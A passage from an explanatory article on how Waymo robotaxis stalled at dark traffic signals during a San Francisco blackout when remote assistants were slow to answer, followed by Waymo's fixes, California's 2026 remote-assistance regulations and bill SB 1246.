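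### What the car should do when nobody answers

Waymo's engineers had foreseen dark traffic lights and written a rule for them, which the cars followed thousands of times. The weakness was assuming that a remote assistant would answer promptly, which was reasonable for one dark signal but not for dark signals across a third of a city. Waymo called the situation a "novel challenge". San Francisco replied that widespread power cuts and earthquakes are certain to happen, whatever companies call them. City dispatchers had also struggled to get an effective response from Waymo's emergency line in June 2025, when five calls took 38 minutes.

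The design envelope therefore has to include both loss and overload of the remote link, which are different conditions. Waymo had designed its cars to find a place to pull over if they lost contact with the assistants. According to Waymo, the assistants were available but slow during the blackout, and some cars stayed at intersections because they were still waiting for an answer. A requirement about a lost connection would not necessarily cover an answer that is ten minutes late.

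Engineers could set a time limit for each request a car can send to a remote assistant and specify what the car does if no answer arrives in time. At a dark traffic signal, it might proceed as at a four-way stop if the way is clear, or turn off the road and park. The right choice depends on why the engineers wanted confirmation. Skipping the check does little harm if it rarely changes what the car does, but if it sometimes prevents a crash, going ahead without it means taking a risk the engineers had decided to avoid.

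To reduce these checks, Waymo can now mark a region as having a blackout, which lets its cars cross dark signals more decisively and with fewer requests. An alert also warns staff when requests about dead signals suddenly increase. In effect, one decision about a region replaces thousands of answers about individual intersections, so the workload no longer grows with the number of cars. But a wrong decision now affects every car in the region.

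This fix also lets the cars do more without a person, as the numbered argument would lead us to expect when the human fallback becomes unreliable. But it applies to power cuts, and the next surge may have another cause. Koopman, who called the blackout "a shot across the bow", and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, think robotaxi operators should meet extra permit requirements once their fleets exceed a certain size. Cummings also wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

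### What regulators now require

California had begun revising its rules before the blackout and approved the changes on 28 April 2026. Under the new rules, a company's safety case must describe what triggers a request for help, how long responses take, and what information the assistant sees. It must also give the average and maximum delays on the link and explain how the company tested that its operations can tolerate them.

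California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) lists further duties. Assistants must be trained, hold a valid driving licence, foreign or domestic, and be able to immobilise a vehicle. Since 1 July 2026, companies have had to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, with staff who know the vehicle's situation. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) adds that officials can declare an area off limits, and a company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes of the message.

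These rules address the calls on hold and the blocked fire engines more directly than the queue of waiting cars. The 30-second limit applies to calls from emergency officials, not to requests from the vehicles. Companies must also report each "immobilization", but the term covers only cars that stop in a traffic lane and have to be retrieved or driven by someone. More than 1,500 of the 1,593 stops in the blackout would not count, because the cars eventually drove on. The utilities commission separately collects data on stops of two minutes or more, but Waymo normally treats that data as confidential.

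San Francisco had asked the CPUC to make emergency planning an early priority. It wanted plans that expand as the fleet grows and joint exercises to test them. The CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal published in September, covers other subjects, including exemptions, permit reinstatement and airports. Senator Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance. In March, he asked NHTSA to investigate the companies' remote operations, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

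California's legislature has gone further, sending Governor Gavin Newsom a bill, SB 1246. The bill would require remote drivers to work in the United States and hold an American licence, according to *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from the Office of Senator Dave Cortese. It would also require at least one remote assistant or driver for every three passenger vehicles, according to *SB 1246* (2026), a summary by the bill-tracking service GovBuddy, though the final text may differ.

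At that ratio, the invented fleet of 1,000 cars would have about 333 people, of whom eight would be busy on an ordinary day. The company would still be well short of the 500 it needs in the blackout.
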